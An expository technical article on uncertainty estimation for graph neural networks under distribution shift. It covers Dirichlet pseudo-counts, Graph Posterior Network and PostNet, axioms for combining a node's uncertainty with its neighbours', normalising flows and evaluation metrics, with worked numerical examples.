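# Uncertainty estimation for graph neural networks under distribution shift: personalised-PageRank message passing and node-level pseudo-counts

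## Background: node classification, kinds of uncertainty and kinds of shift

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers, accounts that pay other accounts, or products that customers buy together. It usually predicts a category for each item from the item's own description and the items linked to it. Uncertainty estimation adds a second output, a number that should be high when the prediction is unreliable. This number matters most under distribution shift, when the data the network receives in use differ from its training data.

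### A citation network with few labels

The standard example is a citation network. Each paper is a node, each citation is an edge, and each node has a feature vector recording which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper. Such a graph is called an attributed graph. The adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge, and the feature matrix $X$, with one row per node, describe it. CoraML, a collection of machine-learning papers, has 2,995 nodes, 16,316 edges, 2,879 vocabulary words and seven topics in the version used in *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021). The paper's method, also called Graph Posterior Network (GPN), spreads learned class counts over the graph.

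Node classification means predicting the label of every node when only some nodes have labels. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, worked with a smaller graph called Cora, of 2,708 papers. They gave their network 20 labelled papers for each of the seven topics, 140 in all, together with the words and citations of every paper. Their two-layer graph convolutional network (GCN) computes

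$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat A\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat A X W^{(0)}\right)W^{(1)}\right).$$

The innermost step of the formula multiplies each paper's word vector by the weight matrix $W^{(0)}$, which compresses it into a short list of numbers. Multiplication by $\hat A$ then replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists. The weight between papers $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ is the number of links at $i$ (counting one link from the paper to itself), so a heavily cited paper contributes little to any single neighbour. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer applies $W^{(1)}$ and $\hat A$ in the same way, which brings in information from papers two citations away. The softmax turns each paper's final scores into positive numbers, one per topic, that sum to one. Training adjusts $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ until the output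 fits the 140 known labels.

Message passing combines a node's representation or prediction with those of its neighbours. On Cora, Kipf and Welling's network classified 81.5% of the test papers correctly. Without its two multiplications by $\hat A$, the network is an ordinary multilayer perceptron that classifies each paper separately, and its accuracy fell to 55.1%. The gap was smaller on PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers in three classes, where accuracy was 79.0% with the multiplications and 71.4% without them.

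Message passing helps because papers mostly cite others on the same topic. The tendency of connected nodes to share a class is called homophily, and its opposite is heterophily. Homophily is usually measured as the fraction of edges that join two nodes of the same class, which is 78.86% on CoraML. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, analysed the effect of averaging in a model graph with two equally large classes. The class means lie at $+r$ and $-r$, the features carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a fraction $h$ of edges join same-class nodes. For a node of the positive class, the average over $d$ neighbours then has mean $(2h-1)r$ and variance $(4h(1-h)r^2+\sigma^2)/d$. With $r=\sigma=1$, $h=0.8$ and 16 neighbours, averaging reduces the mean from 1 to 0.6 and the standard deviation from 1 to 0.32, so the signal-to-noise ratio nearly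 doubles. At $h=0.5$ the mean is zero, and below that it has the sign of the wrong class.

The same links break the assumption behind most statistical guarantees for classifiers that examples are independent draws from one distribution. In a two-layer GCN, changing one paper's words can change the prediction for any paper within two citations. Sample size also becomes harder to interpret, since fifty papers that all cite one another probably give a classifier less information than fifty scattered ones. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth*, make the general point that observing more nodes need not yield more information about the process that generated the graph. This complicates any definition of uncertainty based on what more data would do, including the usual one.

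### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about a label that more data would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) illustrate the difference with a coin in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*. If the coin is known to be fair, the uncertainty about the next toss is purely aleatoric. If its bias is unknown, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which repeated tosses reduce. In a citation network, the topic of a paper that draws equally on neural networks and probabilistic methods is aleatorically uncertain, however many papers the model has seen. The uncertainty about a paper from a field absent from the training labels is epistemic.

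Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*, attribute aleatoric uncertainty to omitted features, errors in features, wrong labels and missing entries. On a graph, the omitted features may include unrecorded edges. The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore depends on what one holds fixed. In a citation graph, for example, collecting more papers of the same kind will not supply a missing citation, but looking up the citation will. The survey notes that recent work disputes the two-way split as too simple. It attributes epistemic uncertainty to the limits of the chosen model family, the finite training sample, and a mismatch between training and test distributions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, call the mismatch distributional uncertainty. More data from the training distribution does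 not by itself remove it, so it is "reducible with more data" only if the new data reflect the test distribution.

### The Dirichlet distribution and its counts

To express both kinds of uncertainty, a classifier needs a distribution over vectors of class probabilities rather than a single vector. The common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. Its density at a probability vector $\theta$ is proportional to $\prod_c \theta_c^{\alpha_c-1}$.

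Its attraction is the ease of the Bayesian update. Suppose the prior is $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ and $n_c$ observations of each class $c$ come in. The likelihood is $\prod_c\theta_c^{n_c}$, and multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a Dirichlet distribution, with parameters

$$\alpha_c^{\text{post}}=\alpha_c^{\text{prior}}+n_c .$$

Posterior counts are prior counts plus observed counts. The mean prediction is $\bar\theta_c=\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c$.

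With two classes, Dir(1,1) and Dir(100,100) both have mean (0.5, 0.5), so a classifier that reports only the mean gives the same output for both. Under Dir(1,1), every value of the first class's probability is equally plausible, whereas Dir(100,100) puts about 95% of its mass between 0.43 and 0.57. One further observation of the first class moves the mean of that probability to 0.67 under Dir(1,1), but only to 0.502 under Dir(100,100).

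We don't observe a single paper's label repeatedly, so a real node has no counts to add. An evidential method instead trains a network to supply them by outputting a Dirichlet distribution in a single pass. In the form that Stadler and colleagues use, the parameters for node $v$ are $\alpha^{(v)}=1+\beta^{(v)}$ in every class. The learned numbers $\beta^{(v)}$ are pseudo-counts, which stand in for the number of examples of each class seen at that node. Their sum over the classes is the node's evidence. Some authors also include the prior's counts in the evidence, which adds the same constant to every node and doesn't change the ranking. Low evidence is meant to signal high epistemic uncertainty, but later work disputes this interpretation.

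### Several measures under the same few names

The entropy of a probability vector $\theta$ is $H(\theta)=-\sum_c\theta_c\ln\theta_c$. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally likely. The table lists common uncertainty measures, as defined in Damke and Hüllermeier, with their values for three two-class distributions.

| Measure | Formula | Dir(1,1) | Dir(100,100) | Dir(190,10) |
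|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the mean (total) | $H(\bar\theta)$ | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.199 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | $\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]$ | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.196 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | $H(\bar\theta)-\mathbb{E}[H(\theta)]$ | 0.193 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Negative evidence (epistemic) | $-\alpha_0$ | −2 | −200 | −200 |
| Differential entropy (epistemic) | $H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha))$ | 0 | −1.93 | −2.79 |
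| Least confidence | $1-\max_c\bar\theta_c$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The entropy of the mean is the same for the first two distributions. Mutual information differs between them because it measures how far the plausible probability vectors lie from their average. The negative evidence also differs, but it ignores the mean. Differential entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is. For a Dirichlet distribution it has the closed form $\ln B(\alpha)+(\alpha_0-C)\psi(\alpha_0)-\sum_c(\alpha_c-1)\psi(\alpha_c)$, where $B$ is the multivariate beta function and $\psi$ is the digamma function. It falls when evidence grows, but also when the mean becomes lopsided, as the last two columns show. It can be negative, so a value of zero does not mean that there is no uncertainty.

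Mutual information can also give counterintuitive results. Damke and Hüllermeier consider an equal mixture of Dir(100,10) and Dir(10,100), which describes someone who is sure that a coin is strongly biased but unsure in which direction. That person arguably knows more than someone with the flat Dir(1,1), yet the mixture's mutual information is about 0.39, twice the flat distribution's 0.193.

Papers use the same names for different uncertainty measures. In the text of their paper, Stadler and colleagues use "aleatoric" for the entropy of the mean, which Damke and Hüllermeier call total uncertainty. In the experiments of Stadler and colleagues, however, the aleatoric score is minus the largest mean probability, which ranks nodes exactly as least confidence does. "Epistemic" may refer to any of three rows of the table. Vacuity, $C/\alpha_0$, represents a lack of evidence and ranks nodes exactly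 as the negative evidence does, while dissonance represents conflicting evidence. The survey by Wang and colleagues swaps these two descriptions. Comparing two papers' "epistemic" columns is therefore of little use until one has checked the formulas.

### How a graph can shift

The terms for distribution shift are fairly settled for data without links. *Drift Happens* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Under covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Under label shift, the class frequencies change. Under concept drift, the same input comes to have a different label. Edges add further ways for graph data to shift, so *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) distinguishes a change in how labels depend on features from a change in how labels depend on structure.

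Shifts in node features are the simplest to produce. Stadler and colleagues replaced the feature vectors of selected nodes with random numbers, either coin flips or draws from a standard normal distribution. Coin flips keep every entry a 0 or a 1, but on average they give a paper about 1,440 of the 2,879 vocabulary words, compared with about 50 for a real CoraML paper. Normal draws give real numbers that no longer indicate whether a word is present.

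A test node belongs to a new class when its class is absent from the training labels. Stadler and colleagues simulated this by withholding the labels of some classes but keeping their nodes in the graph, so message passing still runs through them. On CoraML they withheld the labels of three of the seven classes, and those three contain 45% of the papers. Papers in a new class tend to cite one another, so their neighbours are unfamiliar too, unlike those of isolated corrupted nodes.

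Edges can change while every node feature stays the same. Random rewiring generally lowers homophily, so message passing mixes in more neighbours from other classes. In graphs with very unequal class sizes, random edges mostly join nodes of the same class, and Bahi found that rewiring two such graphs changed little.

Structural shift can be created without altering the data, by choosing training nodes from a different part of the graph than the test nodes. In *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023) built three such splits, each of which ranks the nodes by one property and takes the training nodes from the top half. The popularity split ranks nodes by PageRank, on the assumption that people label well-known pages and much-cited papers first. The locality split ranks them by closeness to one central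 node, measured by personalised PageRank, as when a crawler explores a network outwards from a starting point. The density split ranks them by the local clustering coefficient, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. Over eight datasets, the accuracy of a plain GNN fell by an average of 4.4% under the popularity split, 5.5% under the density split and 13.6% under the locality split.

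Time produces natural shifts. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) trains on arXiv papers published up to 2010 and tests on papers from 2017 onwards. The resulting shift is partly structural, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Bazhenov and colleagues show that their popularity split imitates this effect for datasets without dates. In live systems the graph also grows, and Xu, Mateos Buckstein and Lu (2026), in *Online Bayesian Node Classification on Inductive Graphs under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that must label new nodes as they arrive. *Chasing Label Shifters* (2026) addresses a different temporal problem, in which a known node's label changes between snapshots of the graph. The difficulty there is that the model keeps predicting the old label, rather than that the input is unfamiliar.

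### Scoring an uncertainty estimate

No dataset records the true uncertainty of a node. Wang and colleagues find that this is why there is no agreed metric for evaluating uncertainty estimates. Researchers instead test estimates on tasks where good ones should be useful.

The first is detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) nodes, those whose features, class or connections differ from what the model was trained on. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a random OOD node receives a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary node. Suppose two OOD nodes have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary nodes have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The OOD node has the higher uncertainty in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives 50%. The entropy of a plain GNN's softmax averaged an AUROC of 52.1% on the density split of Bazhenov and colleagues, barely better than guessing, but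 reached 81.4% on the popularity split and 85.7% on the locality split.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not determine the threshold for raising an alarm. The choice of uncertainty measure can also matter more than the choice of model. When Damke and Hüllermeier ran GPN on CoraML nodes with features set by coin flips, two measures of epistemic uncertainty gave very different AUROCs: 54% for the negative evidence and 87% for the differential entropy of the same Dirichlet distributions.

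A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. If ten predictions at 90% confidence include seven correct ones, and ten at 60% include six, the gaps are 20 points and 0, and the ECE is 10 points. A classifier can have a low ECE without being informative. For example, one that assigns 50% to each class at every node of a balanced two-class graph has an ECE of zero but doesn't help decide which nodes a person should check.

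An accuracy-rejection curve tests that decision directly by plotting the accuracy of the remaining predictions as the most uncertain ones are discarded step by step. Suppose seven of ten predictions are correct, so accuracy starts at 70%. If the two most uncertain predictions are both wrong, discarding them raises accuracy to seven in eight, or 87.5%. Discarding two at random would leave it at 70% on average.

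Improving one of these scores can worsen another, particularly on graphs. A model may still assign the right topic to a paper with scrambled words because all the paper's neighbours share that topic. High uncertainty for that paper improves the AUROC but worsens the accuracy-rejection curve.

### Why an overconfident softmax is dangerous

A softmax output corresponds to the mean of a Dirichlet distribution without its evidence. Its entries must sum to one over the known classes, so even a node unlike anything in training can receive a high probability for one class. Wang and colleagues give this as the source of false confidence under distribution shift. In fraud review or clinical triage, a system typically processes cases above a confidence threshold automatically and sends the rest to a person. Overconfidence therefore lets through cases that a person should have reviewed, with no visible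 sign of failure.

On familiar data GNNs often err in the safe direction: several studies have found them underconfident. Bahi's model graph shows how shift can reverse this. Let a classifier be calibrated on a source graph with homophily $h_s$, then apply it unchanged to a target graph with homophily $h_t$. A prediction with log-odds $t$ carries confidence $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function, but is correct with probability $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where

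$$\kappa=\frac{g(h_t)}{g(h_s)},\qquad g(h)=\frac{2h-1}{1+4\rho\,h(1-h)},$$

and $\rho$ is the signal-to-noise ratio $r^2/\sigma^2$ of the features, with $\sigma^2$ the noise variance as before. Take $\rho=1$ and a source homophily of 0.8. If homophily falls to 0.6, $\kappa$ is about 0.28, and predictions made with 90% confidence are right about 65% of the time. If homophily rises to 0.9, the same predictions are right 97% of the time and the classifier is underconfident. Noisier features, by contrast, push in one direction only, towards overconfidence. Bahi confirmed that direction on five real graphs, where the gap between confidence and accuracy grew steadily with the noise. On one of them, roman-empire, confidence began 7 points below accuracy and ended 57 points above it.

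## Why uncertainty from a node's features alone misleads on a graph

Some estimators detect unfamiliar inputs without using edges. The Posterior Network (PostNet), which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann introduced in 2020 for data without edges, measures how densely training examples lie around an input and converts that density into pseudo-counts of evidence, which are low in sparse regions. On a citation network, PostNet scores each paper by its words alone, and this produces two kinds of error.

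### Two errors of a feature-only score

A faulty import might garble the abstract of a paper on neural networks. The words would then resemble nothing in the training set, so the evidence from the paper's features would be close to zero. But if ten ordinary neural-network papers cited it, there would be little doubt about its topic.

Stadler and colleagues created this situation on CoraML by replacing the features of one paper at a time with random draws from a normal distribution, leaving its neighbours clean. Evidence from the features alone separated corrupted from clean papers with an AUROC of 100%. GPN, which also uses the neighbours' counts, still classified 81.5% of the corrupted papers correctly. Someone who reviewed every paper with low feature evidence would therefore spend about four-fifths of their time on predictions that were already right.

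Clean neighbours help only if the model combines them well. In *CUQ-GNN*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) added Gaussian noise to a random subset of CoraML's test papers and reported 18% accuracy for GPN and 82% for a variant that pools the neighbours' predictions differently.

The other error is failing to flag an unfamiliar node. A paper from a field absent from the training labels may still use common words such as "learning", "data" and "model". Its features then lie in a dense region and it receives ample evidence, although most of the papers it cites belong to the same unknown field. When Stadler and colleagues withheld three of CoraML's seven classes, PostNet's evidence detected papers from those classes with an AUROC of 70.1%, compared with 87.3% for GPN. Some of that gap may come from training, because GPN also uses the edges when learning its features. A comparison within one trained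 GPN avoids this problem. On the test papers, its evidence scored 81.0% before any exchange with neighbours and 86.3% afterwards. On Amazon Photos, a graph of products that customers buy together, the two figures were 76.6% and 92.0%.

Averaging evidence over a paper's neighbours can reveal differences that are hard to detect from one paper. Suppose evidence is normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 100 for papers in known fields, a mean of 60 for papers in an unknown field, and a standard deviation of 40 for both. A single paper's evidence then gives an AUROC of 76%. If we replace it with the average over nine neighbours, each with an 80% chance of coming from the paper's own group, the group means move closer together, to 92 and 68, but the standard deviation falls to about 14 and the AUROC rises to 88%.

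*What Information Matters?* (2026) describes the same weakness for classifiers in general. When the structure shifts but the features still look familiar, a model that relies on links between features and labels can be overconfident, and the shifted nodes go undetected. A model that relies on structure alone can likewise miss a node whose features have shifted if its neighbourhood is familiar. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty estimation, therefore treats graphs as a case that standard methods do not cover and that needs structure-aware estimates.

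### What early mixing hides

A standard graph convolution does use the edges, but it mixes features in its first layer. Take two papers, A and B, linked only to each other. Counting each paper's link to itself, both have two links, so every weight in the network of Kipf and Welling equals $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2}=1/2$. The first layer gives both papers the same input,

$$\tfrac12 x_A+\tfrac12 x_B ,$$

and every later layer preserves the equality. Let the single feature be the number of familiar words. If A has 0 and B has 10, both papers enter the network as 5. The same happens if A has 10 and B has 0, or if both have 5. The class probabilities, and any uncertainty computed from them, are identical in all three cases, so they cannot reveal which paper was strange, or whether either was.

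In a larger graph, papers have different neighbours, so their outputs differ. But each hidden value is still a sum, and one cannot tell from the sum alone how much of it came from the paper itself. Stadler and colleagues note that this makes it unclear whether a GCN's uncertainty responds properly to strange features.

In their experiments on CoraML, three uncertainty methods built on a GCN classified only 18% to 21% of papers correctly when the papers' features were replaced with normally distributed noise. Guessing among the seven classes would give about 14%. One method used an energy score, which summarises the network's raw class scores before the softmax. Its AUROC for detecting corrupted papers was 0.32%, so in nearly every pair of a corrupted and a clean paper, the corrupted one looked more certain. The noise was strong enough to remain after averaging with clean neighbours, and raw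 class scores can grow without limit as inputs move away from the training data. With coin-flip features, a milder corruption, the same three methods classified about 78% to 79% of the corrupted papers correctly.

Running the network again can recover some of the lost information. In *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger and Günnemann (2024) replace a trained network's adjacency matrix with the identity matrix, which leaves each node linked only to itself. In the two-paper example, A then enters as 0 and B as 10. The resulting score depends only on a node's own features. But the network's weights were fitted to averages over neighbours, which are less noisy than single papers, so the inputs in the second run differ somewhat from those used in training.

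### Uncertainty with and without network effects

Stadler and colleagues instead keep two uncertainty estimates for each node from the start. Uncertainty without network effects depends on the node's own features, while uncertainty with network effects also depends on its neighbourhood. In GPN, the first estimate of epistemic uncertainty comes from feature evidence, and the second comes from aggregated evidence, which is the total after the counts have spread over the graph.

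In the table's invented example, each paper has four neighbours, and aggregation is a plain average over the paper and those four.

| Paper | Its own feature evidence | Feature evidence of each neighbour | Aggregated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paper in a known field | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Garbled paper in a known field | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Ordinary-looking paper in an unknown field | 100 | 10 | 28 |
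| Garbled paper in an unknown field | 0 | 10 | 8 |

Feature evidence alone cannot separate the first row from the third. Aggregated evidence separates them easily, but it also makes the garbled paper in the second row look almost normal. This helps when deciding whether to trust the predicted topic, but not when looking for bad data.

A user who doesn't know what kind of shift to expect also doesn't know which of the two numbers to watch. Fuchsgruber and colleagues criticise GPN because each of its scores works only for some shifts, while many applications need a single ranking.

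### Three axioms

Stadler and colleagues propose three axioms for how a node's own uncertainty should combine with that of its neighbours. They kept the wording informal so that the axioms would apply to any model, which leaves each model's designer to choose how to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Axiom 1 covers a node without network effects. Its prediction should depend only on its own features, and its uncertainty should increase as those features differ more from the training features. For a paper with no citations and an unrecognisable abstract, the prediction should fall back on the prior. With seven topics and one prior count for each, every topic has probability 1/7. In CoraML, the papers with the lowest feature evidence included several that had a report header, such as "Internal Report 97-01", in place of an abstract.

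Stadler and colleagues describe this fallback as a state of high aleatoric and high epistemic uncertainty. This holds if aleatoric uncertainty is measured by the entropy of the mean, but expected entropy is lower for the flat Dir(1,1) than for Dir(100,100). The axiom also sets no threshold for concern. Stadler and colleagues note that when inputs differ only slightly from the training data, it is defensible to aim either to tolerate the change or to detect it. GPN's formal guarantee covers only extreme features.

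Under Axiom 2, more evidence from a node's own features should lower its neighbours' epistemic uncertainty once the model takes the edges into account. Suppose a paper has feature evidence of 10 and its only neighbour has 20. Averaging the two equally gives the paper 15. If the neighbour had 100, the paper would have 55. Likewise, a neighbour with anomalous features should make the paper less certain. Stadler and colleagues ranked CoraML's papers by GPN's epistemic uncertainty with network effects. Of the 100 most uncertain papers, 78 lay outside the largest connected part of the graph, so no evidence from that part can reach them.

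Under Axiom 3, a node's aleatoric uncertainty should increase if its neighbours are themselves ambiguous, or if they are individually clear but contradict one another. Suppose one neighbour has counts of 90 for neural networks and 10 for probabilistic methods, and another has 10 and 90. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.325. Averaging the counts gives 50 and 50, with an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two classes. The node's aleatoric uncertainty is therefore high, but its total evidence is still 100, so its epistemic uncertainty is no higher than that of either neighbour.

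### Their origin in belief propagation

The axioms extend an earlier set for graphs whose nodes have no features. *The Power of Certainty* (Eswaran, Günnemann and Faloutsos, 2017) starts from a weakness of belief propagation, an algorithm in which each node holds a probability for every class and updates it using messages from its neighbours. The messages contain probabilities but not how much information supports them.

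In the paper's example, Smith is choosing a phone on the advice of two friends. Alice has done her research and favours iOS by 60 to 40. Bob knows little about phones and favours Android by 65 to 35. If Smith multiplies their probabilities, Android wins with about 55%. Smith could instead use counts to represent how certain each friend is. Alice might have counts of 60 for iOS and 40 for Android, and Bob only 3.5 and 6.5. Adding the counts gives 63.5 for iOS and 46.5 for Android, so iOS wins with about 58%.

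Belief propagation also depends on the difference between the numbers of neighbours in two classes, not their ratio. Having 10 red neighbours and no green ones has the same effect as having 110 red and 100 green. In one synthetic graph, belief propagation gave a node with comparable numbers of red and green neighbours a probability of about six in a billion of being green.

Eswaran and colleagues proposed three axioms to prevent such results:

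- No network effects: if links carry no information about the classes, a node's final belief should equal its prior belief. Friendship and blood group are an example.
- Certainty pulls: a more certain neighbour should have more influence on a node's belief.
- Certainty pools: if a neighbour becomes more certain, the node should become more certain too.

The NetConf algorithm satisfies all three by representing beliefs as Dirichlet distributions and messages as class counts. Each node adds the incoming counts to its prior counts, as in a Bayesian update. On a network of 28,702 authors in four research areas, NetConf classified 81.9% correctly, compared with 76.3% for belief propagation. All labelled authors started with the same certainty because no better information was available, so the test did not use differences in label reliability.

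Stadler and colleagues extended the earlier paper's setting to include node features, so the model estimates a node's initial certainty from its features instead of needing it from outside. The axiom about the absence of network effects now requires strange features to produce high uncertainty. "Certainty pools" became Axiom 2. "Certainty pulls" has no separate axiom, but averaging counts has the same effect, since a neighbour with larger counts moves the average more. They also added an axiom about ambiguity and conflict.

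NetConf and averaging also accumulate evidence differently. Take a node with evidence 10 and two neighbours with 100 each, and assume perfect homophily. NetConf adds the three numbers to get 210, whereas a plain average gives 70. A third neighbour with evidence 10 raises NetConf's total to 220 but lowers the average to 55. Only averaging lets an anomalous neighbour reduce a node's certainty, as Stadler and colleagues want. However, averaging also prevents many agreeing neighbours from raising the node's evidence above their own. With a hundred neighbours at 100 each, the average would be about 99, whereas NetConf's total would be 10,010.

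### What the axioms assume

Damke and Hüllermeier identify two assumptions behind the axioms of Stadler and colleagues. One is a strong form of homophily, in which linked nodes not only tend to share a class but also have similar uncertainty. Otherwise there would be no reason to count one node's evidence towards another's. NetConf is more general because it takes a matrix stating which classes tend to link. Where opposite classes tend to link, it transfers a neighbour's counts to the opposite class. GPN has no such matrix, and *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (2025) reports that another estimator designed for homophilic graphs detects unfamiliar nodes less well as heterophily rises.

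Classifying a conflict between neighbours as aleatoric also assumes that more data cannot resolve it. This is plausible for a pixel, which has a fixed number of adjacent pixels however many images one collects. But a paper can keep gaining citations, and under homophily most new ones should come from its own field and eventually outweigh a misleading neighbour. Damke and Hüllermeier therefore reject Axiom 3 for such graphs and count the conflict as epistemic.

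Meneghini and colleagues object more broadly that all these principles compare nodes, or hypothetical versions of a node, within one fixed graph, so they do not require epistemic uncertainty to shrink as the data grow. A model can satisfy Axiom 2 by passing evidence from well-supported nodes to their neighbours and still assign no more evidence after training on a graph ten times as large.

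## From features to pseudo-counts: density estimation at each node

Before evidence can pass along edges, each node needs pseudo-counts of its own. GPN computes them with the PostNet method, which Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann set out in *Posterior Network* (2020). An encoder network maps a node's features $x$ to a short vector $z$, the node's latent position. For each class $c$, a probability density $P(z\mid c)$ describes where the training examples of that class lie among the latent positions. The pseudo-count is this density times a number of examples:

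$$\beta_c=N_c\,P(z\mid c).$$

In PostNet, $N_c$ is the number of training examples in class $c$. Adding the prior count of 1 gives the Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_c=1+\beta_c$. By Bayes' theorem, $\beta_c$ also equals $N\,P(z)\,P(c\mid z)$, where $N$ is the total number of training examples and $P(z)$ their overall density. The mean prediction is therefore

$$\bar\theta_c=\frac{1+N\,P(z)\,P(c\mid z)}{C+N\,P(z)}.$$

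When training examples are dense near $z$, the prediction approaches $P(c\mid z)$, the share of those examples in class $c$, and when there are almost none, it approaches $1/C$. With two classes, a paper midway between two crowded clusters gets large, equal counts, while a paper in an empty region gets counts near zero.

GPN uses an encoder because density estimation works poorly on raw inputs with many dimensions. Charpentier and colleagues point to image models whose densities fail to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. On CoraML, GPN's encoder has one hidden layer of 64 units and reduces 2,879 word features to 16 numbers. PostNet's results on two tabular datasets remained good with 6 or 10 latent dimensions but got worse with 32.

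### Radial flows

A normalising flow starts from a simple distribution, usually the standard normal, and passes it through a chain of invertible functions with adjustable parameters. GPN uses ten radial layers for each class. A radial layer moves a point $u$ to

$$z=u+\frac{b\,(u-z_0)}{a+\lVert u-z_0\rVert},$$

where training sets the centre $z_0$, the positive number $a$ and the number $b$, which must exceed $-a$ to keep the function invertible. A negative $b$ pulls points towards the centre, and a positive $b$ pushes them away. The new density at $z$ is the old density at $u$ divided by the factor by which the layer stretches volume there.

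In one dimension with $z_0=0$, $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, distances near the centre shrink by half, so the density at 0 doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. The point $u=3$ moves to 2.625, where the density falls from 0.0127 to 0.0046. The total probability stays at one because the layer only moves it around. Several layers with different centres can produce distributions far from normal, and they need few parameters. Ten layers in 16 dimensions take 180 parameters per class.

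Adding layers can improve some results and worsen others. Stadler and colleagues tried 6, 10 and 16 layers on CoraML's validation papers. Going from 10 to 16 raised the AUROC for detecting coin-flip features from 84.7% to 94.1%, but lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 75.9% and the AUROC for detecting withheld classes from 87.3% to 84.1%.

### Why the density must integrate to one

Since each density integrates to one, the pseudo-counts of class $c$ integrate to $N_c$ over the whole latent space. Charpentier and colleagues call this fixed total a certainty budget. Training can raise the density around the labelled examples only by lowering it elsewhere, so the model can learn to assign little evidence to empty regions without unfamiliar training examples. The budget also limits the volume of latent space that can have high pseudo-counts. With 20 labelled papers in a class, the region where that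 class's pseudo-count is at least 5 can have a volume of at most 4.

A network that outputs its counts directly has no such limit. Prior Networks, an earlier evidential method, therefore also train on unfamiliar examples, for which the target value of every Dirichlet parameter is 1. Charpentier and colleagues trained one on handwritten digits, with random noise as the unfamiliar examples, and tested it on Japanese characters. When its evidence was used to detect these characters, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) was 53.8%, compared with 94.6% for PostNet, which was trained only on digits. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPR depends on how common each kind of case is.

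Removing the flow from PostNet had a similar effect. On Segment, a dataset of image patches with the class "sky" withheld, the AUPR for detecting unfamiliar patches from the model's evidence fell from 98.1% to 35.5%. Accuracy on familiar patches fell only from 96.5% to 93.1%.

The budget limits volume only in the latent space. Any number of inputs can map to the same latent position, and they all receive the same evidence.

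### How large the budget is

*Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of evidential methods, notes that the budget can be the number of available data points. This fits the interpretation of pseudo-counts as the number of examples seen, but it works badly in high dimensions, where densities are tiny. At the centre of a standard normal distribution in 16 dimensions, the density is about $4\times10^{-7}$. A class with 21 labelled papers would have a count of 0.000009 at its most typical point, so the prior count of 1 would determine every prediction.

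*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) therefore made the budget grow with the number of latent dimensions $H$. Stadler and colleagues adopted the idea and set the budget to $(\sqrt{4\pi})^{H}$, which is about 620 million for $H=16$, although CoraML has only about 150 training papers. At the centre of a standard normal density, the budget times the density is $2^{H/2}$, or 256. With seven equally common classes, dividing by seven gives a count of about 37, which is large enough to outweigh the prior.

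The unit of evidence is therefore a design choice. For the same normal shape, $2^{H/2}$ is 8 with six latent dimensions and 256 with 16, regardless of the number of training papers. The unit does not affect how nodes rank within one trained model, at least when the score is total evidence, so changing the budget after training leaves the AUROC unchanged. The budget does affect the fit during training, but not by much. Multiplying it by the number of classes lowered the AUROC for withheld classes on CoraML from 87.3% to 86.4%.

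*Natural Posterior Network* also replaces the separate class densities with one density for all classes. A softmax then divides the total evidence among the classes. This saves computation and lets the method predict quantities as well as classes, but GPN keeps one density per class.

### The loss for one labelled node

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy $-\ln\theta_y$, where $y$ is the true class. A Dirichlet distribution assigns plausibility to many vectors $\theta$, so PostNet and GPN minimise the average cross-entropy over them, which has a closed form. The loss also subtracts the entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

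$$\mathcal L=\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_y)-\lambda\,H(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)).$$

The difference between the two digamma values, called the uncertain cross-entropy (UCE), is small when the total $\alpha_0$ is large and nearly all of it belongs to the true class. The entropy term favours spread-out distributions and so discourages excessive evidence. In GPN, the $\alpha$ in this formula already includes the neighbours' counts.

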